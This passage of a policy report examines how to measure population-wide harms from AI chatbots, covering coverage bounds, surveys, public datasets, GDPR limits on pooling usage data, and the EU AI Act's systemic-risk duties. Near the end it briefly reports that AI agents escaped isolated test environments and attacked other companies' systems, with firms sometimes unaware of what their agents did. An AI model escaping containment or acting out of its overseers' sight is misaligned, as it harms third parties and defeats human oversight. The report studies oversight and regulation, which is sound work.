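| Assumption about the unseen 40% | True rate | How the assumption could fail |
|---|---|---|
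| None | 0.06% to 40.06% | It can't, if c and p are right |
| Harm is as common as in the seen part | 0.1% | People who avoid the provider's view may differ from those who don't |
| Harm is at most ten times as common | 0.06% to 0.46% | Ten is a guess |
| Each topic is as risky as in the seen part, but the mix of topics differs | 0.27% in the example below | Another model may have weaker safeguards |
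| A random sample of 3,000 unseen conversations contains no harm | 0.06% to 0.1%, with 95% confidence | The sample may not be random |

For the fourth row, suppose role-play makes up 4% of the conversations the observer sees, and that 1% of role-play conversations are harmful, compared with 0.0625% of the rest. Together these give the observed rate of 0.1%. If half of the unseen conversations were role-play, about 0.53% of the unseen conversations would be harmful, and the overall rate would be 0.27%. The observer would need an outside source, such as OpenRouter's figures, for the mix of topics in the unseen conversations.

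The last row shows how much a small random sample of the unseen conversations would help. If 3,000 of them showed no harm, the unseen rate would probably be below 0.1%, which would bring the upper limit down from 40% to 0.1%. But if only a fifth of the people invited to share their conversations agreed, the sample itself would have 20% coverage, and the rate among those who declined would still be unknown.

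The formula also assumes that c and p are known. Both are uncertain, p because classifiers make mistakes and c because nobody publishes the total use of all models. The value of c also depends on the unit used to measure use. A provider with many programmers among its customers could have a large share of the world's tokens but a small share of the world's users.

### Surveys, panels and donated conversations

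National surveys avoid the coverage problem because they sample people regardless of which model they use. *How People Use ChatGPT* cites a survey in which 28% of US adults had used ChatGPT by late 2024, more than any other chatbot. The Pew Research Center put the share who had ever used it at 34% in early 2025. Surveys can also cover loneliness or political views and include people who don't use AI, so they are one of the few sources that could reveal accumulation. They would have to repeat the same questions for years, and like the long-run panels described earlier, they couldn't show cause on their own.

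People don't report their own use reliably, though, because they forget and may not want to admit that they ask a chatbot for comfort. Surveys will also reveal little about distributed misuse, since fraudsters have no reason to answer honestly. To study correlated failure, researchers could survey companies about which models and cloud hosts they depend on.

User panels record what people do, so they don't rely on people's memory. In March 2025, Pew analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to share it. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to Google search pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. The searches that produce summaries may differ from the rest, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. Still, Pew measured an AI product's possible effect on behaviour across many websites without data from Google. Browser panels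 like this one miss what people do in phone apps.

Researchers can read the text of conversations that users donate, as they did in the study of donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan mentioned earlier, and such collections can cover several providers. However, donors may withhold whatever embarrasses them most, and the samples are small. OpenAI's figures for July 2025 imply about 26 messages per user per week, so 5,000 donors would send 130,000 messages a week, and a problem that affects one message in 10,000 would appear 13 times. That might be enough to notice the problem, but not to tell which users it affects.

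### Public datasets and routers

WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to a chatbot in return for permission to publish what they wrote and the replies. An edition released in 2025 contains about 4.8 million conversations. Researchers can check each other's work on it, which they can't do with a provider's logs, and can send the same prompts to several models to see whether they make the same mistakes. It is much less useful for estimating how common a harm is, because the conversations may not be typical of ordinary use. Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat, and many attempts to test the models' limits in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. People who know that strangers may read their words probably also leave out some of the conversations that matter most.

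Public posts can be even more misleading. One 2025 study collected descriptions of AI use from sites such as Reddit and Quora, and ranked therapy and companionship first. But OpenAI's classifiers assigned only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages to relationships and personal reflection. People may be more likely to post about a conversation that helped them through a divorce than about a reworded email. OpenAI's figure is also uncertain because its sample leaves out some users.

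Routers such as OpenRouter can count use across providers week by week. Aubakirova and colleagues analysed requests totalling more than 100 trillion tokens, but they used only the records of each request, such as its time, length and model. To identify topics, OpenRouter ran a classifier on about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who allowed this in return for a discount. The researchers, who work at OpenRouter and its investor Andreessen Horowitz, call the data representative, but OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers and more than 80% of the tokens were in English. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its API processed 6 billion tokens a minute, enough to match the study's total in less than 12 days.

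OpenRouter's data is still some of the best evidence on correlated failure available to outsiders. According to *Demand for LLMs* (2025), developers on OpenRouter can name one model as the fallback for another, so the company could count the applications that would switch to the same substitute in an outage. It could also notice misuse that one account splits between providers, each of which would see only part of it. OpenRouter's public figures are less complete than its internal ones, because some applications don't let it display their usage.

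### Official statistics

Hospital and election records capture outcomes, which logs do not, and can also tighten the coverage bound. Suppose all 50 million users in the medicine example live in the United States, and the provider can see 60% of them. The bound allows up to 20 million injuries a year among the other 40%. But the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that harm from medicines, whatever the cause, puts almost 500,000 people in hospital each year. If every injury led to a hospital admission and doctors recorded the cause correctly, the injury rate among all 50 million users could be no higher than 1%.

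Small harms are much harder to detect in such records. The 5,000 injuries in the example would be 1% of those admissions, and a change of that size could easily have another cause.

Election results have the same weakness. The shift of 0.1 percentage points per person in the earlier example would change the gap between two parties by 0.2 points. The gap in the US national presidential vote moved by about 6 points between 2020 and 2024, for many reasons. A chatbot's effect might decide a close race, but no one could find it in the totals alone. Researchers would need something like the staggered regional release described earlier.

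### Why the provider is indispensable, and why it isn't enough

Tamkin and colleagues argue that Clio offers insights that are difficult or impossible to get by other means, and the volume of ChatGPT use supports their claim. ChatGPT users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. The problem that turned up 13 times a week among 5,000 donors would appear 1.8 million times a week in the provider's logs, enough to compare countries, age groups and versions of the model.

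Providers can also work faster than anyone else. Anthropic now samples conversations every day, and found that questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sudden rise in dangerous questions about a new drug would show up just as quickly. A national survey might take months to detect it, and only if the survey included a relevant question. The provider can then change the model and measure the result, which outside observers can't do.

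The first reason not to rely on the provider alone is that it has a stake in the results. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data even when publication would serve the public. The dispute over retention shows that customers can also press a provider to see less. Providers do sometimes publish bad news. OpenAI released its estimate of users with signs of suicidal intent, and Anthropic released its rates of disempowerment. But outsiders can't tell which analyses a company ran and didn't publish, or which it decided not to run. Unless the law gives researchers access, as EU law does for some data from very large online platforms, they depend on what the company chooses to release.

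Even a provider with no such interest would see only its own traffic, and little of what happens after the chat. Anthropic has begun to address the second gap by surveying about 9,700 Claude users and linking their answers to a sample of their sessions. Those who delegated the most work to Claude were the most optimistic about their own careers. But the survey measured expectations, not what happened to people's jobs, and its respondents weren't representative. About 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of the US workforce. People who stopped using Claude because it had harmed them would be unlikely to appear in the survey.

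A provider's records could be combined with outside records to estimate how many cases both have missed. Epidemiologists sometimes do this with two incomplete lists. Suppose a provider finds 200 users who took a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice, poison centres record 100 such patients, and 10 people are on both lists. The provider has found a tenth of the poison centres' cases. If it has also found a tenth of all cases, there are about 2,000 in total. The estimate is too low if serious cases are more likely than mild ones to reach both lists. Someone would also have to match patients' names with chatbot accounts.

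## What do data protection and confidentiality allow when usage data are pooled?

Matching poison-centre patients with chatbot accounts requires handling the names and illnesses of people who never expected a hospital and an AI company to compare records. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs such work. It also applies to simply counting conversations, because software that sorts them processes personal data even if no employee reads them.

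Suppose two rival online pharmacies each run a medicines chatbot on the same model. Over a year, Pharmacy A's chatbot handles 400,000 conversations with customers, Pharmacy B's handles 100,000, and the model provider's own consumer chatbot handles 2 million conversations about medicines. A medicines regulator wants to know how often the model gives dangerous advice, so it needs all three companies' counts of conversations and dangerous answers.

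### Who is responsible for the data

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf and must follow its instructions. When a customer asks Pharmacy A's chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner, the pharmacy is the controller. The provider, whose model generates the answer, is normally the pharmacy's processor. If she asks the provider's own chatbot, the provider is the controller.

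These roles change if the provider decides on its own to search both pharmacies' conversations for dangerous advice. It would then be choosing the purpose, and Article 28 of the GDPR treats a processor that does this as a controller, which needs its own legal justification. A simpler route is for each pharmacy to instruct the provider to count the dangerous answers in that pharmacy's conversations. The provider would remain a processor and could run the same classifier for both. If all three companies design the study together, they may be joint controllers and must agree on each company's responsibilities. The EU Court of Justice has held that a company can be a joint controller without access to the data.

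The provider can't avoid these rules just by working with data that contain no names. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. According to its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data that are personal for a controller are also personal for anyone who processes them on its behalf, even if the processor couldn't identify anybody itself.

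### Why health data need a second justification

Any use of personal data needs one of six legal bases. A pharmacy that checks its own chatbot could rely on legitimate interests. It would have to show that it has a genuine interest, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that its customers' interests don't outweigh its own. The EDPB counts it in a controller's favour if the controller anonymises the data and immediately deletes the originals. A regulator can't rely on legitimate interests for its official tasks and needs a law that gives it the task.

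Health data need a further justification because Article 9 prohibits their use unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests are not one of the exceptions. The category is broad. In a 2024 case about a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon, the Court of Justice held that the details customers enter when ordering pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even if no prescription is needed.

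The exceptions that might fit the study are explicit consent, public health work under a specific law, and statistics or research, which also need a basis in law. Some countries have such a law, including Germany, which allows the use of health data for statistics without consent if the controller's interest considerably outweighs that of the people concerned. In countries without one, a provider acting on its own initiative might need explicit consent from another company's customers.

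The GDPR also limits the purposes for which a company can reuse data. The customer typed her question to get an answer, so a new use has to be compatible with that purpose. The law presumes that statistics are compatible if there are safeguards, on the understanding that the results are aggregates and nobody uses them to make decisions about particular people. This covers a count of dangerous answers but not a search for the accounts behind a fraud, which aims to act against their owners. A provider has to justify that search in another way, such as by its interest in preventing fraud. Accumulated harm is therefore easier to study lawfully than distributed misuse, at least when no health data are involved.

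Turning conversations into anonymous totals is itself a use of personal data and needs a legal basis. The EDPB presumes that the legal basis for the original use also covers the anonymisation if it belongs to the same activity and serves the same purposes. A pharmacy that obtained explicit consent both to answer questions and to check the quality of the answers therefore has a stronger case that its consent covers these totals than one that mentioned only answering questions.

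| Step | Controller | Possible legal basis | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks a pharmacy's chatbot a question | Pharmacy | Contract, plus explicit consent for the health data | The customer has to understand what she is agreeing to |
| The provider counts dangerous answers on a pharmacy's instructions | Pharmacy | Legitimate interests, plus the original consent | The consent may not cover safety checks |
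| The provider counts them across all its customers on its own initiative | Provider | Legitimate interests | It may have no exception for health data |
| The regulator receives individual records | Regulator | A public task laid down in law | A law has to give it that task |
| The regulator receives anonymous totals | None | None needed | The totals have to be truly anonymous |

### When a total stops being personal data

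The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU Court of Justice decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took control of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017 and then invited its former shareholders and creditors to comment. The SRB passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. The Court accepted that the coded comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no reasonable way to identify the people who wrote them. But the SRB could identify them when it collected the comments, so it should have told them that Deloitte would receive their data.

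Suppose the two pharmacies find 290 dangerous answers, 200 at A and 90 at B, and prepare a file with a code, date, age, town and medicine for each. The file is personal data for the pharmacies. It might not be personal data for an independent university that can't obtain the key to the codes. It could be for a regulator that can order the pharmacies to hand over the key, because the EDPB considers a way of identifying people reasonably likely to be used if the law provides access to the missing information. The pharmacies would also have to name the university among the recipients of their customers' data, as the SRB should have named Deloitte.

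The EDPB proposes three criteria for deciding whether data are anonymous:

- No Record Isolation: the data contain no combination of values that is unique to one person. The pharmacies' file fails if only one record is about an 83-year-old in a small town who takes lithium.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record with information about the same person elsewhere, such as a hospital's list of admissions.
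- No Inference: nobody can use the data to reach a conclusion that is both specific and meaningful. A specific conclusion is about one identifiable person. A meaningful one is also liable to affect that person, depends on the data, and could not come from general knowledge.

Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous, and data that fail one may still be, but then the controller has to look more closely at whether someone could pick out an individual. The risk of that must be insignificant in practice, though it can be above zero.

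The regulator wants two numbers, 290 dangerous answers and 500,000 conversations, and these would easily count as anonymous. More detailed totals might not. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company reports that it pays its engineers €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them form a team that costs €480,000, so anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. A regulator could reveal a village's figure in the same way by publishing one total for a region and another for the region without that village.

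The EDPB suggests testing whether a conclusion depends on someone's data by producing the results with and without that person's records, the same comparison that differential privacy is based on. If the conclusion doesn't change, it comes from knowledge about people in general. A bank may infer from old loan records that a new applicant is a bad risk, but that doesn't make the old records personal data about the applicant.

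The assessment can be simplified or contextual. A simplified assessment ignores differences in what each recipient can find out, so a controller may treat data as personal when they aren't for the actual recipients. A contextual assessment is based on what each recipient could realistically do, which is closer to the legal test but easier to get wrong. If the regulator published its table, it would have to consider everyone who might read it, including investigative journalists.

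Data are not anonymous if an attacker can identify even one person and tell that the identification is correct. The CLIOPATRA attack on Clio's published clusters could therefore matter legally even if it exposed few people. Anthropic's reply that the attack is impractical is in effect an argument about context.

### Where the rules stood in late 2026

Neither the guidelines nor the planned changes to the GDPR were final by late November 2026. On 7 July, the EDPB adopted a version of the guidelines for public consultation, and *Digital Rulebook* (2026), an article by the law firm Lewis Silkin, still called them a draft on 10 November.

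The changes to the GDPR are part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes two that bear on this case. The Commission wanted the definition of personal data to say that information isn't personal for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person behind it. It also wanted to confirm that companies can develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interests. According to the law firm Legance (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the new definition in February 2026. They thought it would materially narrow the concept of personal data.

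The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that it kept the existing definition of personal data. Lewis Silkin explains that a new Article 25a would instead clarify when coded data are personal, in line with *EDPS v SRB*. The privacy group noyb reads the text very differently. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, noyb thinks that user IDs and internet addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR, and that companies would largely decide for themselves whether their data are personal. Both accounts could be partly right, because the clause could change how companies apply the definition without changing its wording. The clause might change little for an independent university, because the Court's ruling already applies.

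The Council also kept a version of the rule on legitimate interests. This could help the provider in the pharmacy case, but the provider would still need an exception for the health data. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* mentions an exception for developing and operating AI systems, to which the Council has added safeguards. The Commission's version of this exception, as Rijo describes it, would allow sensitive data left over in training sets. That probably would not cover a study that deliberately looks for medical conversations.

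The European Parliament was further behind. Its negotiators presented a first draft report in July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). noyb's *Ranking* counted more than 1,000 amendments on privacy. On 24 November, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted that negotiations could begin only once Parliament had adopted its position.

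### Confidentiality between companies

A contract can forbid the provider to disclose even anonymous figures. For example, Pharmacy B's contract may prevent the provider from revealing that B's chatbot gives dangerous advice in 0.09% of conversations, although that figure identifies no individual. Many business contracts also let the provider use a customer's traffic only to deliver the service, keep it secure and comply with the law. Under such terms, the provider could breach its contract just by counting the dangerous conversations, even if the GDPR allowed it. Confidentiality clauses usually make an exception for disclosures that the law requires, so the provider could answer a binding request from the regulator even where it couldn't share the figure with a voluntary study.

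Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. This could include the instructions that Pharmacy B wrote for its chatbot, which the regulator would need to determine whether the model or the set-up caused the bad advice. EU trade secret law doesn't stop companies from giving information to public authorities when another law requires it, but it gives them a reason to refuse requests from a university.

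Competition law restricts what A and B can learn about each other. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and an exchange of recent sales volumes between rivals can count as one. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are less strict about combined figures if it is hard to work out any one company's share. But with only two companies, each can work out the other's figures. If the regulator published the pharmacies' totals of 290 dangerous answers in 500,000 conversations, A could subtract its own 200 and 400,000 and learn that B had 90 in 100,000, a rate almost twice its own. The regulator could add more pharmacies to the total or publish only the combined rate of 0.058%, although A could still estimate B's rate from the combined rate if it knew roughly how many customers B had.

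Professional secrecy also restricts what can be shared. In Germany, a doctor or pharmacist who reveals a patient's secret without authority commits a crime. Since 2017, the law has allowed them to share secrets with outside service providers as far as the service requires. That would cover sharing a secret to generate an answer for the patient, but probably not for the provider's own research project.

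Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities that apply the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. They may request only strictly necessary data, which they must keep secure and delete once they no longer need them. This should reassure the pharmacies, and Article 78 doesn't prevent authorities from warning each other or the public. But deleting data makes slow trends harder to study. If the regulator deletes the 290 records after its first assessment and later adopts a stricter definition of dangerous advice, it can't recount the old cases to see whether the model has improved.

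### Keeping data and deleting them in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Its federal health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, cover most pharmacies, doctors and insurers, and suppliers that handle patients' data for them. They generally don't cover consumer chatbots, so a question about ibuprofen may be protected in a pharmacy's application but not in a consumer chatbot. HIPAA lets a pharmacy give patient data without the patient's permission to a public health authority authorised to collect them. A supplier may remove the identifying details to produce its own statistics only if its contract with the pharmacy allows this.

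American courts can also force a company to keep data it has promised to delete. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times's 2023 copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve the ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete, because they might contain evidence. The order covered people who had deleted their conversations and most business customers who used OpenAI's API, but not Enterprise and Education customers or those with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already saved. The court later ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

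The order shows that a court can override a provider's promise to delete user data, though a provider can't hand over data it never stored. The GDPR lets a company refuse to erase data it needs for a legal claim, but a US court order is not in itself a legal obligation under EU law, so the company needs another justification for keeping European users' data. The saved logs would have given an assessor a valuable record of how the model behaved over several months, but nobody had designed them for that purpose, and the people in them had not agreed to a study.

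### Computing a total without sharing the data

Some of these conflicts disappear if the companies can calculate a result together without showing each other their data. In multi-party computation, each participant splits its number into random pieces and gives one to each of the others. Suppose the pharmacies store their own logs and run the counting software themselves, so that the provider doesn't know their results. Pharmacy A has 200 dangerous answers, pharmacy B has 90, and the provider has 1,000 in its own chatbot. Each picks three numbers of up to four digits whose sum ends in its count, written with four digits (0200 for A).

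| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's count (0200) | 6,117 | 2,950 | 1,133 |
| B's count (0090) | 4,402 | 8,815 | 6,873 |
| Provider's count (1000) | 3,508 | 1,264 | 6,228 |
| Last four digits of the column's sum | 4,027 | 3,029 | 4,234 |

Each company adds up the pieces it holds and announces the last four digits of the sum. The three announced numbers add up to 11,290, whose last four digits, 1,290, are the correct total. No single piece reveals anything about the count it came from. A can work out that the other two counts add up to 1,090, but not what B's count is, unless the provider publishes its own figure or shares its pieces with A.

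More complicated work, such as running a classifier on whole conversations, is easier in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer chip. Participants can check which program the enclave is running before they send it encrypted data, and the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read that data.

These methods help most with secrets between companies. Companies do not see their rivals' figures, which reduces the competition problem and protects trade secrets. The methods also help companies meet the GDPR's requirements to use no more data than necessary and to keep them secure. In 2015, Estonian statisticians used multi-party computation to link 10 million tax records with half a million education records, to find out whether students who worked were less likely to graduate on time. Estonia's data protection authority took the view that the study did not involve processing personal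 data.

The EDPB's draft suggests a more cautious answer today. The EDPB accepts that encryption can support anonymisation but points out that encryption is designed to be reversible, so a controller has to ask whether anyone with access could decrypt the data. It also says that a contractual promise not to combine the pieces can only supplement technical protection. A cloud company that the pharmacies hire to run an enclave works on their behalf, so the conversations count as personal data for that company even if it can't read them.

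The study also needs the same legal basis as before. If a poison centre and a provider wanted to know how many people were on both their lists, a joint computation could give them a count, such as 10, without showing either one the other's list. Both would still be using health data for a new purpose and would need an exception that covers it. They would also have to check that the result didn't expose anyone, which it might if the lists covered a single small town.

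Joint computation also doesn't check whether the inputs are correct. If Pharmacy B entered 9 dangerous answers instead of 90, whether by mistake or to look better, the total would be 1,209 rather than 1,290 and nobody would notice. The regulator could require an audit of B's count, but the auditor would have to read some of the conversations.

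## What does EU law ask of providers about risks to society as a whole?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the most powerful models to look for certain harms across all uses of a model, although data protection law limits how companies may count harmful conversations. The duty applies only to what the Act calls systemic risk, a defined class of large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. The wording of that definition determines which population-level harms the duty covers.

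### The definition of systemic risk

Article 3(65) combines four elements.

| Wording | Meaning | Effect on population-level harms |
|---|---|---|
| "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" | The risk comes from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models | May exclude harms that any popular model could cause |
| "significant impact on the Union market due to their reach" | Wide use can make the impact significant | Can include small effects on many people |
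| alternatively, "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on people's health, safety or fundamental rights, on public security, or on society in general | The harm need not have happened yet | Can include changes in opinion or mental health, as well as accidents |
| "can be propagated at scale across the value chain" | The harm can spread from the model into the applications built on it | Fits a fault that reaches thousands of deployers |

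A risk must always meet the conditions on capabilities and on spread. Its impact can be significant because of the model's reach or the harm it does.

The condition on capabilities causes the most difficulty. In the earlier example, bad advice about medicines injures 5,000 people a year. A more capable model would probably make fewer such mistakes, so on a strict reading the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. On a looser reading, it is enough that 50 million people rely on the model because it is so capable. Recital 110, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, supports the looser reading, since it describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities and reach. The risk from persuasion fits either reading more easily, because weaker models plausibly can't out-argue competitive debaters.

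### Which models the rules cover

One of the two ways a model can fall under the rules in Article 51 is by having high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A machine that performs a billion billion operations a second would need about 116 days to do that many. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

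The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, its performance on tests and its number of registered end-users. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy and its use of tools can be decisive. Under the Annex, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption is the Act's clearest recognition of reach, and the page on the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* accordingly describes models that may carry systemic risk as "very capable or widely used".

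However, the presumption about business users settles only one criterion, and the Commission still has to decide whether to designate the model. In the running example, the model has 5,000 deployers, so it would fall short of the 10,000 needed for the presumption even if all of them were in the EU. Its 50 million end-users would count too, but Annex XIII sets no threshold for them. Companies that download a model's weights may never register, so they may not be counted.

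Few providers are affected. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts the number at 5 to 15 companies worldwide.

### From Article 55 to the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole EU, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. The duty to assess explicitly covers risks from a model's use as well as its development, so a provider has to consider what happens in other companies' applications.

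The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Providers that follow the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, and those that don't sign it have to do so in another way. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list.

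Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, describe a cycle in which the provider identifies risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, and reduces them if they aren't. Every signatory has to assess four specified risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
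- harmful manipulation, which the Code defines as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers

A signatory also has to compile its own list of further risks from five broad types, such as risks to public health or to society as a whole. The Code's examples include public mental health, democratic processes and concentration of power. To stay on the list, a risk needs the same characteristics as in Article 3(65). Growth with the model's reach is a "contributing" characteristic, which supports keeping a risk on the list but isn't essential.

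Most of the population-level harms in earlier sections therefore depend on the provider's own judgement.

| Harm | Treatment in the Code |
|---|---|
| A campaign uses a model to persuade millions of voters | Specified, as harmful manipulation |
| A model's own slight political lean shifts opinion | Probably not specified, because nobody is targeting anyone; the provider could list it as a risk to democratic processes |
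| Rare medical errors add up across applications | Left to the provider, as a risk to public health |
| Everyday use makes people lonelier | Left to the provider; public mental health is an example |
| Every employer's system rejects the same applicants | Left to the provider; non-discrimination is an example |
| A faulty update disables many applications at once | Left to the provider; critical infrastructure is an example |
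| Attackers split a sophisticated cyberattack over many accounts | Specified, as cyber offence |
| A gang splits a romance fraud over many accounts | Left to the provider; the examples don't mention fraud |

The signatory develops scenarios of how each risk it identifies could lead to harm, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. Samwald and colleagues treat the number of business users and end-users as a possible source of risk, and ask providers to take current adoption rates into account. They also define a model to include all the versions that together create the risk, so a provider can't make a risk look small by considering each version separately.

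The rules for setting limits on acceptable risk give less weight to total effects. For the four specified risks, the signatory must define tiers based on the model's capabilities, and may add other measures, such as estimates of the risk. A provider could therefore base its limit for manipulation on how much one conversation influences people in a test, which is only one factor in the total effect on an election. For the risks on its own list, it may use other criteria if capability tiers are unsuitable. This would allow but not require a limit such as "no more than 500 hospital admissions a year".

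### Monitoring and incident reports

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to monitor a model after its release. It lists eleven example methods, which signatories must take into account but don't have to use. One is to log and analyse inputs and outputs in a way that preserves privacy, and a tool like Clio would qualify. Others are to collect users' feedback, run incident reporting forms and watch public forums. A provider could argue that these last three are enough, even though none of them would reveal a harm that users don't notice.

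A signatory to the Code that runs its own applications has to include them in its monitoring, so OpenAI has to monitor its models as part of ChatGPT. The Code has no equivalent rule for applications that other companies build on a model. Signatories do have to document how the model fits into AI systems, but only as far as they know.

The Code also requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe. The evaluators can test how a model responds to a thousand questions about medicines, but they have no right under this measure to see how often people ask such questions or how the model has answered.

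Signatories report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The deadline is counted from the day they learn that their model was involved.

| Consequence | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

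Suppose the provider in the medicine example hears about 50 of the 5,000 injuries. It would have 15 days to report each one and could combine similar cases that occur within that period. The AI Office wouldn't know about the other 4,950, and it couldn't calculate an injury rate without the number of users. A shift in opinion would never lead to a report, because one person changing their mind is not a serious incident. The Code does ask signatories to include patterns from their monitoring that they can connect to an incident, such as combined data on near misses, so a provider that looked for and found such a pattern would have to report it.

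Changes in use can also trigger a new assessment. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report, which describes the model's expected use and justifies why its risks are acceptable. The signatory must update the report if use changes so much that the justification no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. A chatbot that grew from one million users to 50 million might well need an updated report, even if the model had not changed.

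The signatories discuss the Code with the AI Office in a Taskforce that the AI Office chairs. It met on harmful manipulation in March 2026 and on information about real-world use in July. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office explained how analysing usage after release can support monitoring and risk assessment. Such analysis could make providers' monitoring more like Clio's, but CADE reports no new requirement.

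### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In September, after a series of incidents with AI agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

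The rules for inspections focus on the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows inspectors to obtain a model's source code and weights, and any other access that the provider's own employees have. Inspectors could use this access to find a fault, but the AI Office would more naturally send a request for information to learn how many people the fault had reached. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly at EU level, so an increase in use could be a reason to reopen one.

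The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In some requests, the Office asked about outside testing, security and the monitoring of models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. These requests are a step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

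On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, after agents built on their models had escaped from isolated environments and attacked other companies' systems in tests earlier in the year. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still had no overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She wanted to know how many incidents there were and which took place in Europe. She also said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

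These were dramatic events with identifiable victims, and the regulator still struggled to count them. Slow harms spread over thousands of applications would be much harder to count. The AI Office also has limited staff for the work. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Agence Europe reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety.

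### What the Digital Services Act requires of platforms

The EU already had a law about risks that show up only across millions of users, the Digital Services Act of 2022. It has special rules for "very large" online platforms and search engines, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search, which have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The law covers systemic risks from a service's design, functioning and use, whether or not they depend on an advanced capability.

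| | AI Act and Code of Practice | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Providers of the most capable or most widely used models | Platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly EU users |
| Risks to assess | Four specified risks, plus those the provider identifies | Illegal content; fundamental rights; elections, public debate and public security; public health, minors, gender-based violence and wellbeing |
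| Timing | Before release and after important changes | Every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks |
| Outside check | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions | Independent auditors check compliance every year |
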